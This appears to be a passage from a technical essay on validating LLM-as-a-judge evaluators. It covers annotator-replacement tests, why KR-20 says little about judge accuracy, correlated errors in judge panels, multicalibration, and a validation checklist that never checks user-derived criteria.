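In their own tests, GPT-4's gain on MT-Bench stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain passed two only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes or no raised the gain somewhat, but not past two for models as good as the judge.

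The limit is higher for a judge that is clearly better than the model, and rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. A strong 2026 judge grading a small model can therefore save more than half of the labels. So can a judge whose task is much easier than the model's, such as checking that a letter has fewer than 200 words when the model has to write a good letter. But developers most need help with their newest models, and with a judge that is only as able as the model, they will still need at least half as many labels as before.

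### Can the judge replace an annotator?

Sometimes a researcher wants to know whether a judge could take the place of one of the people labelling the data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator, and measure on each item how well that person and the judge match the others.
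2. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Equal results count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because a judge is cheaper, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for making several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

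Suppose that on 100 letters the judge matches the others better than Carla on 12, Carla does better on 15, and they are equal on 73. The judge does at least as well on 85% and Carla on 88%. With a margin of 10 points, the judge has to be clearly above 78%. Its 7-point lead over that threshold could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), so it doesn't beat Carla. The margin matters a lot because, with a large enough one, a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

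On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting methods. This count is generous because each dataset allowed up to 24 chances to pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that agreement within the mixed group isn't meaningfully lower than among people. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-data setups.

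Both tests treat the annotators' shared view as the standard, so a judge that favors long letters as they do will do well. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the judge with a single expert, which is closer to what an applicant with an unusual word limit needs. Passing doesn't mean that the judge's average is right, because a judge may closely match individual annotators and still score one model slightly too high every time.

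### Why internal consistency says little about the judge

Labels are expensive, so researchers have borrowed statistics from educational testing that don't need any. The best known, KR-20, measures internal consistency: it is high when answers that pass one checklist item tend to pass the others. For K items with an average correlation of c, it is roughly

Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c)

Zhu's ten items had an average correlation of 0.098, which gives a reliability of 0.52. The formula does not account for the judge's accuracy. KR-20 was 0.5223 when calculated from Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 when calculated from the correct verdicts, which a perfect judge would have given.

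KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu simulated a judge with Haiku's overall error rate of 4.72% and varied only the answers. KR-20 was 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good and 0.68 when their quality ranged widely. Errors can also raise KR-20 if the judge repeats them within an answer. Haiku tended to do this, which made the items look more consistent, whereas random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47.

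Counting errors item by item is more useful. Haiku made 85 errors, and 25 of them were on five of the 130 checklist items. If the errors had been spread at random, the worst five items would have had about 15. Once a developer knows which items these are, they can reword them, which might remove more than a quarter of the errors. These figures come from one judge and a set of artificial answers, so the exact shares won't carry over, but any team with labels can make the same count.

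### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge can change a model's score even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the old judge has a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 5%, and the new judge has these rates swapped. For a model with a true pass rate of 70%, the measured pass rate falls from 69.5% to 64.5%. A developer who changes judges therefore has to regrade the old answers and remeasure the error rates. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so this can be necessary even when the judge's name stays the same.

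A newer or larger judge isn't always better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or newer one, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Both were between Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models. On LLMBar, the larger of the two was 61.7% accurate, up from 46.3%. No judge was best on every dataset. The tests could have missed small improvements, but accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next.

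### Panels that share their mistakes

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Yang and colleagues tested panels made by asking one judge several times. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the panels' accuracy by a median of 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM, another set of human-labelled comparisons. Predictions that allowed for correlated errors were off by less than a point. The correlation was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and about 0.7 for MiniMax, so extra votes added very little.

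Mixing different kinds of judge helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges from different companies with two typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. On 84 graded items where one decision model, Jev, was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that grade on other items with the same criterion and label. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

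Some of these errors may be reasonable grades. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. The researchers also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. A panel of judges can't fix that, because every judge reads the same incomplete criteria. If a user-derived checklist left out a word limit, for example, every judge would be misled.

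In the researchers' tests, a typical panel never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. Sending only a decision model's uncertain verdicts to one of the companies' cheaper language models cut costs on most datasets but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. With more expensive language models, the largest gain was 3.7 points over the best judge in that test, but at most 1.7 points when the comparison also included the cheaper models. Panels can still help against a bias that their members don't share. For example, a vote of five model families greatly reduced GPT-5's preference for its own programs.

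### Multicalibration

When a calibrated judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall but overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones. Multicalibration requires the judge to be calibrated within many groups at once, such as pairs where the first answer is longer, or where only one answer comes from the judge's own model family.

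*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to an open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. A second program receives the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. From human votes, it learns where the confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts it. On five datasets, the median reduction in error was about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The program's inputs did not include these groups, and adding them reduced the average errors further. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset.

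This could correct biases that no one has thought to look for, but it needs a lot of labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which had about 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on MT-Bench, which had 709, though small samples also make the measure noisier. The guarantees are weakest for rare groups, which would include applicants with an unusual word limit. The method also defines bias as a departure from the human votes, so if voters reward padding, the adjusted judge will learn to reward it too.

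Correcting for bias can also remove real differences in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that some methods turn moderate differences into ties, so a genuine improvement disappears from the results.

### A validation checklist and its missing step

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone puts a judge to use.

A report should include exact agreement but treat kappa or a similar measure as the main figure, because chance can inflate exact agreement. It should also include the false-accept and false-reject rates, because the corrections in this section require both.

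Evaluations that use a pairwise judge need to show it every pair in both orders. They should also report how far the first slot's win share is from 50%, though the flip rate is a safer measure. Judges that score one answer at a time don't need the swap.

**Evaluators should run the judge at least three times with its randomness turned down and without reusing stored replies.** The runs are cheap and show how much chance contributes to its verdicts. But they should use the settings the judge will have in practice, because consistency can depend on them. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at the lowest randomness setting but as few as 70% at a higher one.

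Testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, will show whether it is good at only one kind of task. About half of the 21 judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all of them. Developers still need labels on their own answers to find the judge's error rates on those answers.

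The rule that a judge whose repeated runs agree more than 95% of the time should have a position bias below 0.10 adds little to the swap test, and its thresholds are hard to defend. A judge with a reliability of 0.94 and a severe position bias would not be checked. DeepSeek V3.2, with a bias of 0.094, would pass even though it chose the answer in one position in about 59% of its verdicts.

The list has no check for length bias because Norman and colleagues' measurements suggested that the bias was negligible. Those measurements are doubtful, so it would be safer to add a test that pads the better answer half the time and the worse answer the other half.

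None of the five steps examines the checklist itself. This is a serious gap when the items come from users, because every method in this section assumes the human labels are correct. If a model misreads the applicant's complaint when turning it into a checklist, and hired annotators grade with that checklist, a judge that applies it perfectly will have no measured errors but will still pass letters the applicant can't send.

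The missing step is to check the items with the users. A developer can show each person the items drawn from their complaint and ask which are wrong, whether any are missing, and which would be a reason to reject a letter. The same people can then accept or reject some new letters without seeing the judge's verdicts. This lets the developer estimate the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates against the right standard, the users' own decisions. The estimates require a fair number of letters. If an applicant accepts 30 and the judge fails none of them, the judge's false-reject rate could still be almost 10%. Few applicants will read that many, so a developer would have to pool the results for similar items, such as word limits, across many users.
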